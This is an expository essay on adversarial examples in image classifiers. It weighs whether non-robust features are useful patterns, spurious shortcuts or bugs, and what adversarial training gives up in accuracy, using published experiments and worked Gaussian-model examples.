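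Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and pneumonia appears in 80% of hospital A's scans and 20% of hospital B's. A rule that answers "pneumonia" whenever it detects A's token is right 80% of the time. If the token and the label are both coded as +1 or −1, the token's usefulness, which is the average product of the two, is 0.6. A test set from the same two hospitals will give the same two figures, however large it is. But if a third hospital uses A's kind of token and has pneumonia in only 20% of its scans, the rule will be right 20% of the time there, and the average product will be −0.6.

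The token is large and bright, so a small perturbation could not hide it. By the 2019 definition it is a robust feature. Resistance to small perturbations and reliability under new conditions are therefore separate properties, as some possible examples illustrate:

| | Still predicts the label under new conditions | Stops predicting it |
|---|---|---|
| A small perturbation cannot reverse it | The outline of a dog | A hospital's metal token |
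| A small perturbation can reverse it | The fine texture of a dog's fur | A scanner's faint noise pattern |

The permuted-target experiment is evidence that networks use patterns from the bottom row, but not about which column those patterns belong in.

Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule that works on ordinary test data but fails under different conditions. To demonstrate one, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but dropped to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned position rather than shape. Both predicted the label equally well in the training images, so more images of the same kind would not have helped. They think that adversarial perturbations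 are "at least partly" a consequence of shortcut learning.

Researchers do not agree on what makes such a pattern spurious. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found that very few of the 65 papers they reviewed relied on causal definitions. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a person would use, or caused social harm. The token is open to all four objections, but the only objection to a non-robust feature might be that a person would not use it.

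The statistical definition would not settle whether a pattern is reliable. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. Neither causes the other, but the phase of the moon affects both, so the brightness of the night will probably remain a fairly good predictor of the tides.

### Is the 2019 thesis a special case?

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued in the *Distill* discussion that the 2019 thesis is a special case of a view that researchers on distribution shift already held. Distribution shift is any difference between a network's training data and the data it handles later. Photographs contain many superficial statistics that predict the label but play little part in how people recognise objects. Training rewards a network for using these statistics, and the network fails when something disturbs them. Fog may disturb them, but an attacker does so deliberately, which makes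 an adversarial perturbation a worst-case distribution shift.

Part of their evidence came from an experiment in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019). Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies make up its broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies make up its fine detail. Yin and colleagues kept only the high frequencies of ImageNet photographs, then trained and tested networks on the results. The filtered images look plain grey to people unless the contrast is amplified, but the networks still classified more than 50% of them correctly among 1,000 classes. Other networks exceeded 30% accuracy on images that kept only the lowest frequencies and looked like blobs of colour.

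This experiment involved no perturbations and no attacked network, so copying cannot explain the result. Ordinary photographs do contain predictive patterns too faint for people to notice. But a network trained only on fine detail may not use the same patterns as one trained on whole photographs. Yin and colleagues also found that PGD perturbations computed for a standard CIFAR-10 network are spread about evenly across the frequencies, so high-frequency patterns are only part of what the attack alters. This helps explain why defences that remove fine detail, such as JPEG compression, have failed.

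Gilmer and Hendrycks also argued that adversarial training can make a network less reliable under other kinds of shift. They reported that it reduced accuracy under fog from 85.7% to 55.3%, but in the original results, published in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), those figures are for CIFAR-10 images with severely reduced contrast. The correct fog figures support the argument about as well, since accuracy fell from 76.6% to 44.2% in the heaviest fog and from 90.4% to 72.7% on average over five strengths of fog.

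Other kinds of damage had the opposite effect. Yin and colleagues tested several networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of artificial corruption. One network used AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of image transformations during training and was tuned only for accuracy on unmodified images. Accuracies are averages over five strengths:

| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
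|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.3% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 68.8% | 85.6% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Average over corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Yin and colleagues attribute the pattern to frequency. Adversarial training makes a network rely more on low frequencies, which helps when noise or blur damages fine detail and hurts when fog changes the broad areas of light. But this explanation is incomplete. When they trained a network on images with random noise that had the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The adversarially trained network also loses accuracy on unmodified images, by about half as much as it does under fog in the table.

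Adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on patterns like the metal token. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) studied linear regression with "core" features, which stay reliable, and "spurious" ones, whose correlation with the label may change. Adversarial training under an L1 or L2 budget increased reliance on the spurious features. Under an L∞ budget, it did so only if the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones.

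The dual norm from Goh's formula suggests why. Suppose that there is one feature of each kind, and that both closely match the label in the training data. The model can give the core feature a weight of 1, or give each feature a weight of 0.5:

- An L2 attacker can change the output by ε times the length of the weight vector. The length is 1 in the first case and √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 in the second, so using both features is safer.
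- An L∞ attacker can change it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases. If the spurious feature's values were twice as large, it would need a weight of only 0.25 and the sum would fall to 0.75.

Spreading the weight protects the model against the attacker but makes it vulnerable to changes in the spurious correlation. Moayeri and colleagues add that the correlation can improve adversarial robustness if it still holds in the test data. So spurious correlations in this sense cannot alone explain adversarial vulnerability.

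Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the high-frequency result as another example of useful patterns that people do not understand. They disagreed that the field had already taken their view. They said most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would not have, caused, for example, by decision boundaries that lay too close to the data. They agreed that small-norm perturbations are only a small part of what a network should withstand, and added that their concern was how far networks and people rely on the same features.

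Gilmer and Hendrycks's account fits adversarial examples that come from generalising features well, but it does not explain those that are bugs. Nakkiran's network for black and white squares failed because it had memorised the random noise in mislabelled images, and that noise was not even a superficial statistic of the data.

### Artefacts that predict

Most of the debate treats a non-robust feature as either a real pattern or an error. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner proposed a third possibility, that some are artefacts, meaning systematic patterns an instrument creates as it processes a signal. One of his examples is lens flare, which is not in the scene but is good evidence of a bright light.

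Artefacts can mislead people who do not know what causes them. The pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, and a listener who does not know about the Doppler effect might conclude that the horn itself has changed. Weather forecasters who understand the effect use it to measure speed. Buckner also discusses the Gibbs phenomenon. If an engineer adds up smooth waves to approximate a signal with a sudden jump, the sum overshoots beside the jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. In a heartbeat recording, the overshoot could help to locate the beats, but using its height to calibrate a pacemaker could be a serious mistake.

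Buckner concludes that predictive success is not enough to show that a feature is a sound basis for scientific reasoning. Discarding such a feature may waste information, but using it without understanding its origin is risky. The feature might be a real pattern that human senses miss, like the additional colours some birds can see in each other's plumage.

The argument is sound, but it conflicts less with the 2019 claim than it may seem. A network computes its features from the image, so if a feature predicts the labels of new photographs, the photographs must contain information about those labels, even if the network represents it in a strange form. Similarly, the Gibbs overshoot predicts the position of the jump only because the signal has a jump there. A predictive artefact is therefore still a useful feature by the 2019 definition.

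The possibility of artefacts matters more for the claim that robustness requires giving up information. If an artefact poorly encodes something that a network could detect more reliably, removing the artefact need not lose any information. Buckner counts Goh's mixtures of a robust, useful feature and fragile noise as artefacts of this kind, since the robust feature alone would predict at least as well.

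To identify artefacts, Buckner recommends triangulation, or applying many different methods to the same data. A pattern that appears under all of them is less likely to be a product of any one method. The results so far are mixed. Five network designs learned from perturbations computed for a ResNet-50, and the leading kernel features of several architectures looked alike. But Li and colleagues found that networks trained without labels made little use of non-robust features, although the way the researchers built their images may partly explain this.

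Triangulation can also fail if all the methods use the same photographs, because they can all pick out a pattern that came from the cameras, the image compression or the way someone collected the images. For example, networks of many designs could learn to use the metal token, so it would pass the test. Triangulation can help to separate a network's own artefacts from patterns in the data, but it does not help to separate reliable patterns from unreliable ones.

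### Misleading detail in unmodified photographs

A feature's usefulness is an average, so a useful feature can still point to the wrong class in some images. For example, if two classes are equally common, a feature that is always +1 or −1 and has a usefulness of 0.3 points to the wrong class in 35% of images, even with no attacker and no change in conditions. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a search for photographs in which non-robust features mislead a standard network in this way. They call such features natural jammers.

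They searched the 4.3% of ImageNet photographs (2,140 images) that their adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified correctly and their standard one did not. These made up about 18% of the standard network's errors. When they repeated the comparison with 17 adversarially trained networks of several designs, the set ranged from 3.1% to 5.3% of the photographs.

These percentages do not measure how often non-robust features mislead, because any two separately trained networks will disagree about some images, and each will sometimes be right where the other is wrong. Zhang and colleagues do not report a comparison between two standard networks, which would show how much disagreement to expect without any difference in robustness.

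The set was also unstable. Cropping 2% from the edges and resizing the photographs removed 738 of the 2,140 images from the set and added 873 others. Zhang and colleagues infer that the vulnerability moves from image to image instead of disappearing. A simpler explanation is that many of these photographs are borderline cases, which almost any small change can move into or out of the set.

They got their causal evidence by changing the fine detail. Filtering it out corrected some of the standard network's mistakes. They also combined the fine detail of these photographs with the coarse structure of photographs that both networks had classified correctly. If the detail contained a pattern that worked in any photograph, the standard network should often have repeated its original mistake on these hybrids, but it did so only 0.17% of the time. When they split a photograph and recombined its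 own two parts, the wrong answer returned 99.9% of the time, so the procedure itself did not cause the low rate.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the structure of the photograph it came from. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that networks learn most from perturbations computed for individual images. But the new host photographs may also have been too easy for the detail to matter, since the standard network could classify most of them from their coarse structure alone. The grafting experiment is good evidence that the detail does not act as a marker for the wrong class when moved to other photographs, but weaker evidence that alignment matters.

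Even if fine detail caused all of these errors, the patterns in it could still be useful over the whole distribution. The errors would show that the patterns have limited use, but not that the correlation is a coincidence or will fail elsewhere.

### Medical images under changed conditions

Mouton and colleagues, whose random-target experiment found useful non-robust features in medical images, also tested their networks on MedMNIST-C. It contains the same test images with artificial damage such as noise, blur, contrast changes and JPEG compression. Two tasks showed large differences in balanced accuracy:

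| Task and test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue slides), original | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans), original | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| OctMNIST, corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training gave the best results on corrupted images for every task except PneumoniaMNIST. The accuracy of networks trained only on non-robust features mostly fell to slightly above chance, but they still did well on PneumoniaMNIST. Mouton and colleagues conclude that non-robust features raise accuracy under familiar conditions and lower it under new ones, so developers should decide whether to use them based on where they expect to deploy the network.

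The advice is reasonable, but the test may make adversarial training look more useful than it is. The standard networks were not trained on these kinds of corruption, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that data augmentation could narrow the gap. On CIFAR-10-C, AutoAugment had higher average accuracy than adversarial training and lost no accuracy on unmodified images. The result also depends on which corruptions a benchmark includes, since adversarial training helps with noise and blur but can reduce accuracy on foggy images.

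A pattern can stop helping a network classify images for two reasons. Noise or blur may hide it from the network, even though it still predicts the label. Or the pattern may remain visible while its relationship to the label changes, as with the metal token at the third hospital. Corruption tests mostly examine the first problem. Testing for the second requires clear images from an independent source, which Mouton and colleagues suggest as a useful next step.

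Two of the three senses of "spurious" do not apply to the patterns that new networks learn from ordinary PGD perturbations. These patterns occur in the data distribution, and they are not merely coincidences of the training sample. This conclusion does not extend to every perturbation, since Nakkiran's non-transferring ones taught a new network nothing useful.

Non-robust features may still be spurious in the third sense, as patterns that fail when conditions change. Some clearly become unusable when image quality changes, but the experiments do not measure how many would predict the wrong label in good images from elsewhere. The 2019 test on CIFAR-10.1 used new photographs, but the makers of that set followed the original procedure closely. A more demanding test would train one network on the permuted-target set and another on the robust-feature dataset, then try both on clear photographs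 of the same classes from different cameras and collections. A much larger drop in accuracy for the first network would be evidence that non-robust features are more often spurious in this sense than robust ones.

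## What does a classifier give up when it is made robust?

Whether or not non-robust features would survive a change of camera, they help networks classify the photographs that developers usually test them on. According to Ilyas and colleagues, a network becomes robust by losing its sensitivity to these features, which is different from correcting a mistake. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

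1. Standard training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label.
2. An attacker can reverse some of these patterns with changes too small for people to notice.
3. A network that relies heavily on such a pattern will err when an attacker reverses it.
4. Developers who want a robust network must therefore reduce its reliance on these patterns, even though they help it classify ordinary images.
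5. Nothing in the training data separates these patterns from legitimate ones, so the choice of what to ignore has to come from people.

On this view, a network that labels a perturbed picture of a pig "airliner" has responded to real evidence, as its training encouraged. People object because the perturbed picture looks the same to them as the original, so Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon". Salvatore and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a misalignment between networks and human perception, and discuss them alongside AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human values and intentions.

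The fourth step leaves open whether a robust network must drop a pattern or can keep using it with less weight. In the fifth step, a norm and a budget are a crude way to decide what to ignore, because adversarial training penalises every change of answer within the budget and none outside it, regardless of whether a person would think the answer should change.

### Removing non-robust features from the images

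If the argument is right, standard training should produce a robust network when only robust features predict the labels. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building the robust-feature dataset, with the procedure that Li and colleagues later reused:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, record the network's activations g(x) in the last layer before the class scores.
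3. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class, as a starting point.
4. Adjust this image in 1,000 gradient steps of length 0.1 so that its activations come as close as possible to g(x), keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.
5. Give the finished image the label of x.

The fourth step solves

minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂ over all images x_r

There is no perturbation budget, so the starting image can change until it looks like x.

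The random starting image is there to make all other patterns useless. Any pattern that the robust network ignores should remain as it was in the starting image, which was chosen without regard to the label. Ilyas and colleagues wanted a dataset in which

average of y · f(x_r) = the original usefulness of f, if the robust network uses f, and 0 otherwise

They could only approximate this because they had no list of the features that the robust network ignores. They had to assume that matching the activations would not change those features.

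As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the adversarially trained one. They then used standard training on both datasets and tested the new networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ordinary images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
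| Standard, robust-feature dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The control shows that rebuilding images from a network's activations produces robustness only if the activations come from a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues got similar results when the new network's design differed from that of the network that supplied the activations, so the images did not simply encode that network's weights. Starting from random noise instead of photographs, and taking 10,000 steps, gave 84.10% standard accuracy and 29.40% robust accuracy at the larger budget.

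The standard accuracies of over 85% on both datasets are further evidence that the two kinds of pattern largely duplicate each other on CIFAR-10, so losing one lowers accuracy much less than you would expect from how well a classifier can do with that kind alone.

### Why the recovery is only partial

Training on the robust-feature dataset closes 56% of the gap between standard and adversarial training at a budget of 0.25, and 31% at 0.5. Since the training method stayed the same, the change in the data must have caused the improvement. Engstrom and colleagues therefore treat the dataset as a counterexample to any claim that a standard ingredient of training, such as stochastic gradient descent, makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data. They do not claim that the data are the only cause.

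To find where robustness was lost, Ilyas and colleagues attacked a new network on three sets of images, with a perturbation budget of 0.25. Its robust accuracy was 77.33% on the rebuilt images it had trained on, 62.49% on test images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% on ordinary test images. About half of the drop comes from moving to unseen images, and the other half from moving from rebuilt images to ordinary ones.

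Another likely reason is that training on the dataset neither rewards nor penalises sensitivity to non-robust features. If a faint texture is unrelated to the labels, responding to it doesn't reduce the loss, but the network may still respond to it by accident. Nakkiran's black and white squares are an extreme case, where a network became fragile even though the only useful feature in the data was robust. Adversarial training does penalise accidental sensitivity, because the loss rises as soon as an attack finds it.

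Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much larger perturbation budget, which makes the test harder, and found a much larger gap. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 61.6% after adversarial training and 2.0% after standard training on the robust-feature dataset. Their measure of whether a perturbation alters features of the data suggests that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features, which they consider a clear explanation for the gap. If so, the experiment never fully created the condition it was meant to test, and its failure at large budgets is weak evidence against the features account.

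The quality of the source network matters too. *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training* (2022) improves adversarial training by adding a second dataset. New networks trained on images rebuilt with this improved source network were more accurate and more robust than those trained on images rebuilt with an ordinary adversarially trained one. This fits the idea that better robust features produce better data. It also means that the rebuilt dataset contains information the source network learned from many other images, so its effect does not come purely from removing information.

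### Was the robustness real?

Robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) found in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* that networks trained on the robust-feature dataset have vanishing gradients, meaning the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is close to zero. PGD uses this gradient to search for a perturbation, so it can fail even when a successful one exists.

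Overconfidence is one common reason that gradient-based attacks fail. Under the usual loss, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability that the network gives to wrong classes. If that probability is one in a billion, the gradient is tiny, and a computer may round it to zero. An attack that works by trial and error doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use the gradient.

Tsilivis and colleagues report that the networks fail against attacks that avoid gradients or adapt to the problem, which they describe as "shattering a long standing claim in the community". But they say this happens once the perturbation is large enough, so the smallest budgets may be unaffected. Ilyas and colleagues had tried up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a second attack with a different loss, and no choice of attack or step size lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points. Both attacks follow gradients,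 but the second uses the raw class scores before the network converts them into probabilities, so overconfidence interferes with it less. The 48% at an L2 budget of 0.25 is therefore probably at least partly real, though it may be too high.

Li and colleagues also found limited robustness when they tested with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients. Networks trained on robust-feature datasets were much less robust than the adversarially trained networks that had supplied the features. Networks trained on these datasets without labels had no meaningful robustness, and results with labels varied a lot with the data augmentation used. They concluded that the vulnerability may not come from the data alone, and that developers may have to change both the data and the training.

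Tsilivis and colleagues tried a more direct way to put robustness into the data. They treated the pixel values of the training images as adjustable numbers and repeated three steps:

1. Fit a neural tangent kernel classifier to the current training images.
2. Attack a separate batch of images with PGD.
3. Adjust the training images, and optionally their labels, to lower the classifier's loss on the attacked batch.

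On MNIST digits, with an L∞ budget of 0.3, the method raised the robust accuracy of one kernel classifier from 0.07% to 42.94%, while standard accuracy fell only from 98.46% to 97.67%. A convolutional kernel reached 76.62% robust accuracy with only 5,000 optimised images. But the gradients of these classifiers had vanished as well, and networks trained on the images performed poorly against attacks that did not rely on gradients. The gains therefore came partly from data that kept PGD from finding the vulnerability.

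These results weaken the claim that standard training on suitable data is enough for robustness. They are much weaker evidence against the argument that robustness requires a network to lose sensitivity, because adversarial training removes sensitivity directly. They even suggest that training has to penalise sensitivity to fragile patterns, because making those patterns useless for classifying the training data is not enough.

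### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues also proved what robust training does in a simple mathematical model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the "image" x comes from a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. The two classes are therefore identical clouds of points on opposite sides of the origin. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values under which the observed data are most probable. It then classifies x by

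sign(wᵀx), where w = Σ⁻¹μ

If the coordinates vary independently, each weight is the coordinate's mean divided by its variance. A coordinate with a small mean can therefore get a large weight if its variance is even smaller.

The first theorem measures how much an attacker can raise the learner's loss. In its proof, the attacker pays a penalty proportional to C times the squared length of the perturbation, instead of facing a fixed budget. If the variances along the d independent directions are s₁, …, s_d, the increase in loss is, up to a constant factor,

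Σ [ (C·sᵢ / (C·sᵢ − 1))² − 1 ]

Suppose the data have variances of 1 and 0.01 in two directions, and C is 200. Attacks then increase the loss by about 3.01, of which 3.00 comes from the direction with the smaller variance. If both variances were 0.505, which gives the same total, the increase would be only 0.04. For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction. Ilyas and colleagues describe the vulnerability as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance, one set by the natural variation of the data and the other by the attacker's norm.

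Unlike an ordinary attack, this one raises the Gaussian loss by pushing each point further from the mean of its own class. On average, this also pushes half of the points away from the other class. The theorem therefore shows how badly the estimated distribution fits attacked data, not how many points the classifier gets wrong.

The second theorem describes what the learner estimates when it trains on perturbed data. It still finds the true mean, but it overestimates the variances. If the true variance of a direction is s, the learned one is

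s_r = s/2 + 1/λ + √( s/λ + s²/4 )

The number λ falls as the budget grows, so a larger budget adds more variance. The formula is easier to interpret in terms of standard deviations, since it is equivalent to

√s_r = ½ · ( √s + √(s + 4/λ) )

The extra 4/λ makes little difference in directions with a large variance, but it can dominate when the variance is small. The classifier then treats a precise measurement as a noisy one and gives it less weight. The theorem holds for small enough budgets and a slightly simplified attacker, whose perturbations must have a fixed average squared length instead of each having a limited length. The simplification matters less as the number of dimensions grows.

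### A worked example

Suppose μ is (1, 0.1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.1. Each coordinate's mean is one standard deviation from zero, so a classifier that used either coordinate alone would be right 84.1% of the time. But an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.2 can move the second coordinate by two of its standard deviations, or the first by only a fifth of one.

Standard training gives these weights:

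w = (1/1, 0.1/0.01) = (1, 10)

For robust training, set 1/λ to 0.1, which corresponds to training perturbations with a typical length of about 0.29. The learned standard deviations are ½(1 + √1.4) ≈ 1.09 and ½(0.1 + √0.41) ≈ 0.37, so the learned variances are about 1.19 and 0.137. The weights become

w_r = (1/1.19, 0.1/0.137) ≈ (0.84, 0.73)

The accuracy of a linear classifier under an L2 attack of size ε is

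Φ( (wᵀμ − ε‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Σ is the true covariance. With the standard weights, the average score for the correct class is 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, and its standard deviation is √(1 + 100 × 0.01) ≈ 1.41. An attack of size 0.2 lowers the score by 0.2 × √101 ≈ 2.01, which wipes out the whole advantage. With the robust weights, the average score is 0.91 and the same attack lowers it by only 0.22.

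| Classifier | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (1, 10) | 92.1% | 49.7% |
| Robust | (0.84, 0.73) | 86.1% | 79.4% |
| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 78.8% |

The standard classifier's weights are the best possible for unperturbed points. Robust training makes the classifier worse on those points but more resistant to attack. In this model, robustness therefore means giving up useful information, as it must if the 2019 argument is right.

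In this example, the standard classifier's robustness also depends on how developers choose to measure perturbations. If they measured each coordinate in units of its own standard deviation and allowed perturbations of length 0.2 in those units, the means would be (1, 1), both variances would be 1, and the standard classifier would keep 88.8% accuracy under attack. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe robust training as imposing a prior, a preference for some features over others that does not come from the data. The perturbation budget sets the strength of this prior.

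### Why the gradients become clearer

Tsipras and colleagues noticed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people than those of standard networks, which usually look like noise.

The Gaussian model suggests a reason. The gradient of a linear score is its weight vector, and the two classes differ along μ. In the worked example, the standard weights point almost entirely along the second coordinate, although the classes differ mainly in the first, so the angle between the weights and μ is about 79 degrees. Robust training reduces this angle to about 35 degrees.

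The third theorem concerns the largest angle that any mean could produce. The cosine of that angle is

2√κ / (1 + κ)

where κ is the largest learned variance divided by the smallest. In the example, κ falls from 100 to about 8.7 and the largest possible angle from 79 to 53 degrees. The mean (1, 0.1) happens to be the worst case for the standard classifier. With more than two dimensions, the theorem guarantees an improvement only in the worst case, so for some pairs of classes the gradient may not align any better.

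Clearer gradients can therefore be a side effect of giving narrow directions less weight. The robust classifier in the example has the same estimate of the mean as the standard one and contains no more information about how the classes differ. By analogy, a recognisable gradient does not prove that a network has learned what distinguishes pigs from other things. However, real networks learn their own features and may change in ways that this linear model cannot represent.

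### Does a robust network ignore the patterns or use them less?

Even in the Gaussian model, a robust network does not have to ignore non-robust features. The robust classifier still gives the second coordinate a weight of 0.73, and it is more accurate than a classifier that ignores this coordinate, both on ordinary points and under attack.

Image classifiers might do something similar. It could take a larger amount of an entangled feature to change their answer, or they could reduce the interference between features, as the ResNet-18 results in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* suggest.

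But reducing a pattern's weight can also lose useful information. The robust classifier in the example gives the second coordinate less weight than the evidence justifies, which lowers its accuracy by six percentage points. It misclassifies some points where the first coordinate is misleading and the second is correct but has too little weight to correct the result. So even if we knew whether networks remove patterns or reweight them, we still wouldn't know how much useful information they give up.

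The loss of accuracy also depends on what other features the classifier can use. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which both coordinates predict the label, one of them is fragile, and a perfectly accurate classifier can be perfectly robust. Standard training finds an accurate boundary that depends on the fragile coordinate, and only robust training finds the one that ignores it. The robust classifier gives up a predictive feature without losing accuracy because the other coordinate is sufficient. We would have to measure how often real images allow this.

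### Does adversarial training only treat symptoms?

Critics of adversarial training can accept that it makes a network less sensitive and still consider it a poor remedy. In their view, the underlying problem is that the network has learned something other than what people meant by "pig" or "airliner". Adversarial training reduces the weight of the patterns that a particular attack can alter, but does not teach the network the intended concept, so other attacks may still succeed. The earlier fog results support this view, since adversarial training for small perturbations made networks less accurate on foggy images.

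The method also requires people to supply a set of permitted changes and the right label for every changed image. Developers can assume that small perturbations of a photograph leave its label the same, but for larger or less familiar changes they would have to ask people. That is slow and expensive, and human judgements might have their own weaknesses. Attackers can also use changes outside the set that the developers chose.

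This seriously limits what adversarial training achieves, but it is compatible with the argument of Ilyas and colleagues. If the fragile patterns do predict the label, then the ordinary training objective left out something people wanted, and training against perturbations within a norm budget adds back only a small part of it. Engstrom and colleagues similarly write that networks must learn "the right features" and also be free of bugs. Neither the data nor the norm fully specifies which features those are.

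### When robustness corrects an error

The argument does not apply to bugs. A network that ignored the random noise in Nakkiran's black and white squares would be more robust and identify the colour more reliably, and it would lose no useful information. A classifier would also lose nothing useful by ignoring the noise in Goh's mixtures.

Adversarial training probably both repairs faults in a network and makes it discard predictive information. Crawford and colleagues found that it made networks resist bugs as well as perturbations that alter shared features. Part of a rise in robust accuracy therefore comes from repairing faults, so the rise doesn't measure how much predictive information the network has lost.

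Nakkiran's search found a bug near almost every CIFAR-10 image it tried, but that dataset has only 50,000 training images. Bugs might matter less for networks trained on large and varied datasets, because such networks have less opportunity to overfit. Adversarial perturbations would then persist mainly because networks and people use different features, and making a network robust would remove mostly useful information. This is plausible, and the 2019 experiments support the claim about features. But Crawford and colleagues measured bugs only on CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, so their results do not show whether the share of bugs falls as datasets grow to many millions of images.

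## Must robustness cost accuracy, and how far has it been achieved?

If making a network robust means making it ignore useful patterns, the network should become less accurate on ordinary images. It should also need more training images, because it can learn less from each one. Repairing bugs should not reduce accuracy, since bugs do not help a network classify anything. But a drop in accuracy could also come from a poor training method, and a network can sometimes ignore a predictive pattern without losing accuracy, as in the two-dimensional example by Ilyas and colleagues, where the robust coordinate was enough to classify the data.

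### A dataset where robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues proved that on their toy dataset, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited training data. The strong coordinate matches the label with probability p. Each weak coordinate has mean η times the label, and the attacker has an L∞ budget of at least 2η. If a classifier's standard error rate is e, then

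robust accuracy ≤ e · p / (1 − p)

The proof works because the attacker can make examples of one class look like examples of the other. Suppose that the attacker shifts every weak coordinate of the +1 examples by 2η, so that the weak coordinates look like those of class −1. The classifier then sees the same two kinds of input from both classes, but in different proportions:

| What the classifier sees | Share of attacked +1 examples | Share of unperturbed −1 examples |
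|---|---|---|
| Strong coordinate +1, weak coordinates typical of −1 | p | 1 − p |
| Strong coordinate −1, weak coordinates typical of −1 | 1 − p | p |

Within each row, the classifier cannot distinguish attacked examples from unperturbed ones, so if it answers "+1", it is right about the attacked examples and wrong about the unperturbed ones. It gains most from this answer in the top row, where each percentage point of standard error adds p/(1 − p) points of robust accuracy. For p = 0.95, the ratio is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

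But in this example, a robust classifier need lose at most five percentage points of accuracy, because one that uses only the strong coordinate has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. If the strong coordinate were always right, robustness would require no loss of accuracy. The theorem also assumes that the attacker's budget is large enough to make the weak coordinates look exactly like those of the other class.

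This result fits the features account because the lost accuracy came from real information in the weak coordinates, which can correct the strong coordinate's mistakes. It shows that the trade-off is possible, but not that photographs have this structure.

### Why robust training can need more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a dataset where robustness requires more examples but need not reduce accuracy. Each example is a vector of d values, equal to the label times a fixed vector θ, plus random noise. The vector θ has length √d, and the noise in each value has a standard deviation at most of order d^(1/4).

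One training example is enough for 99% standard accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. On the order of ε²√d examples are enough for 99% accuracy under an L∞ attack of size ε, if ε is at most 1/4. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can succeed with far fewer. With noise at the upper end of the range, any algorithm with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples has an expected robust accuracy close to 50% or lower.

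For instance, suppose there are 10,000 values, each entry of θ is +1 or −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and ε is 0.25. Averaging the training examples, each multiplied by its label, gives approximately these accuracies:

| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 50% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 93% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With one training example, the average score for the correct class is 10,000. The attacker can lower it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 0.25 × 40,700 ≈ 10,200. Only about 4% of that reduction comes from the part of the weights that matches θ, and the rest comes from noise in the training example, which does not predict the labels of new examples. Training on more examples averages out the noise, and a classifier with θ as its weights would be both accurate and robust.

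The difference between one example and four is small, but the number of examples required grows with the number of values in each example. For a fixed ε, multiplying the number of values by 100 multiplies the number of examples required by roughly ten.

In this example, the vulnerability is more like a bug than a feature, because it comes mostly from coincidences in the training sample. The weights combine a robust, predictive pattern with fragile noise, like Goh's mixtures. A need for more data therefore doesn't show that robust networks discard useful patterns, although discarding them could also create that need.

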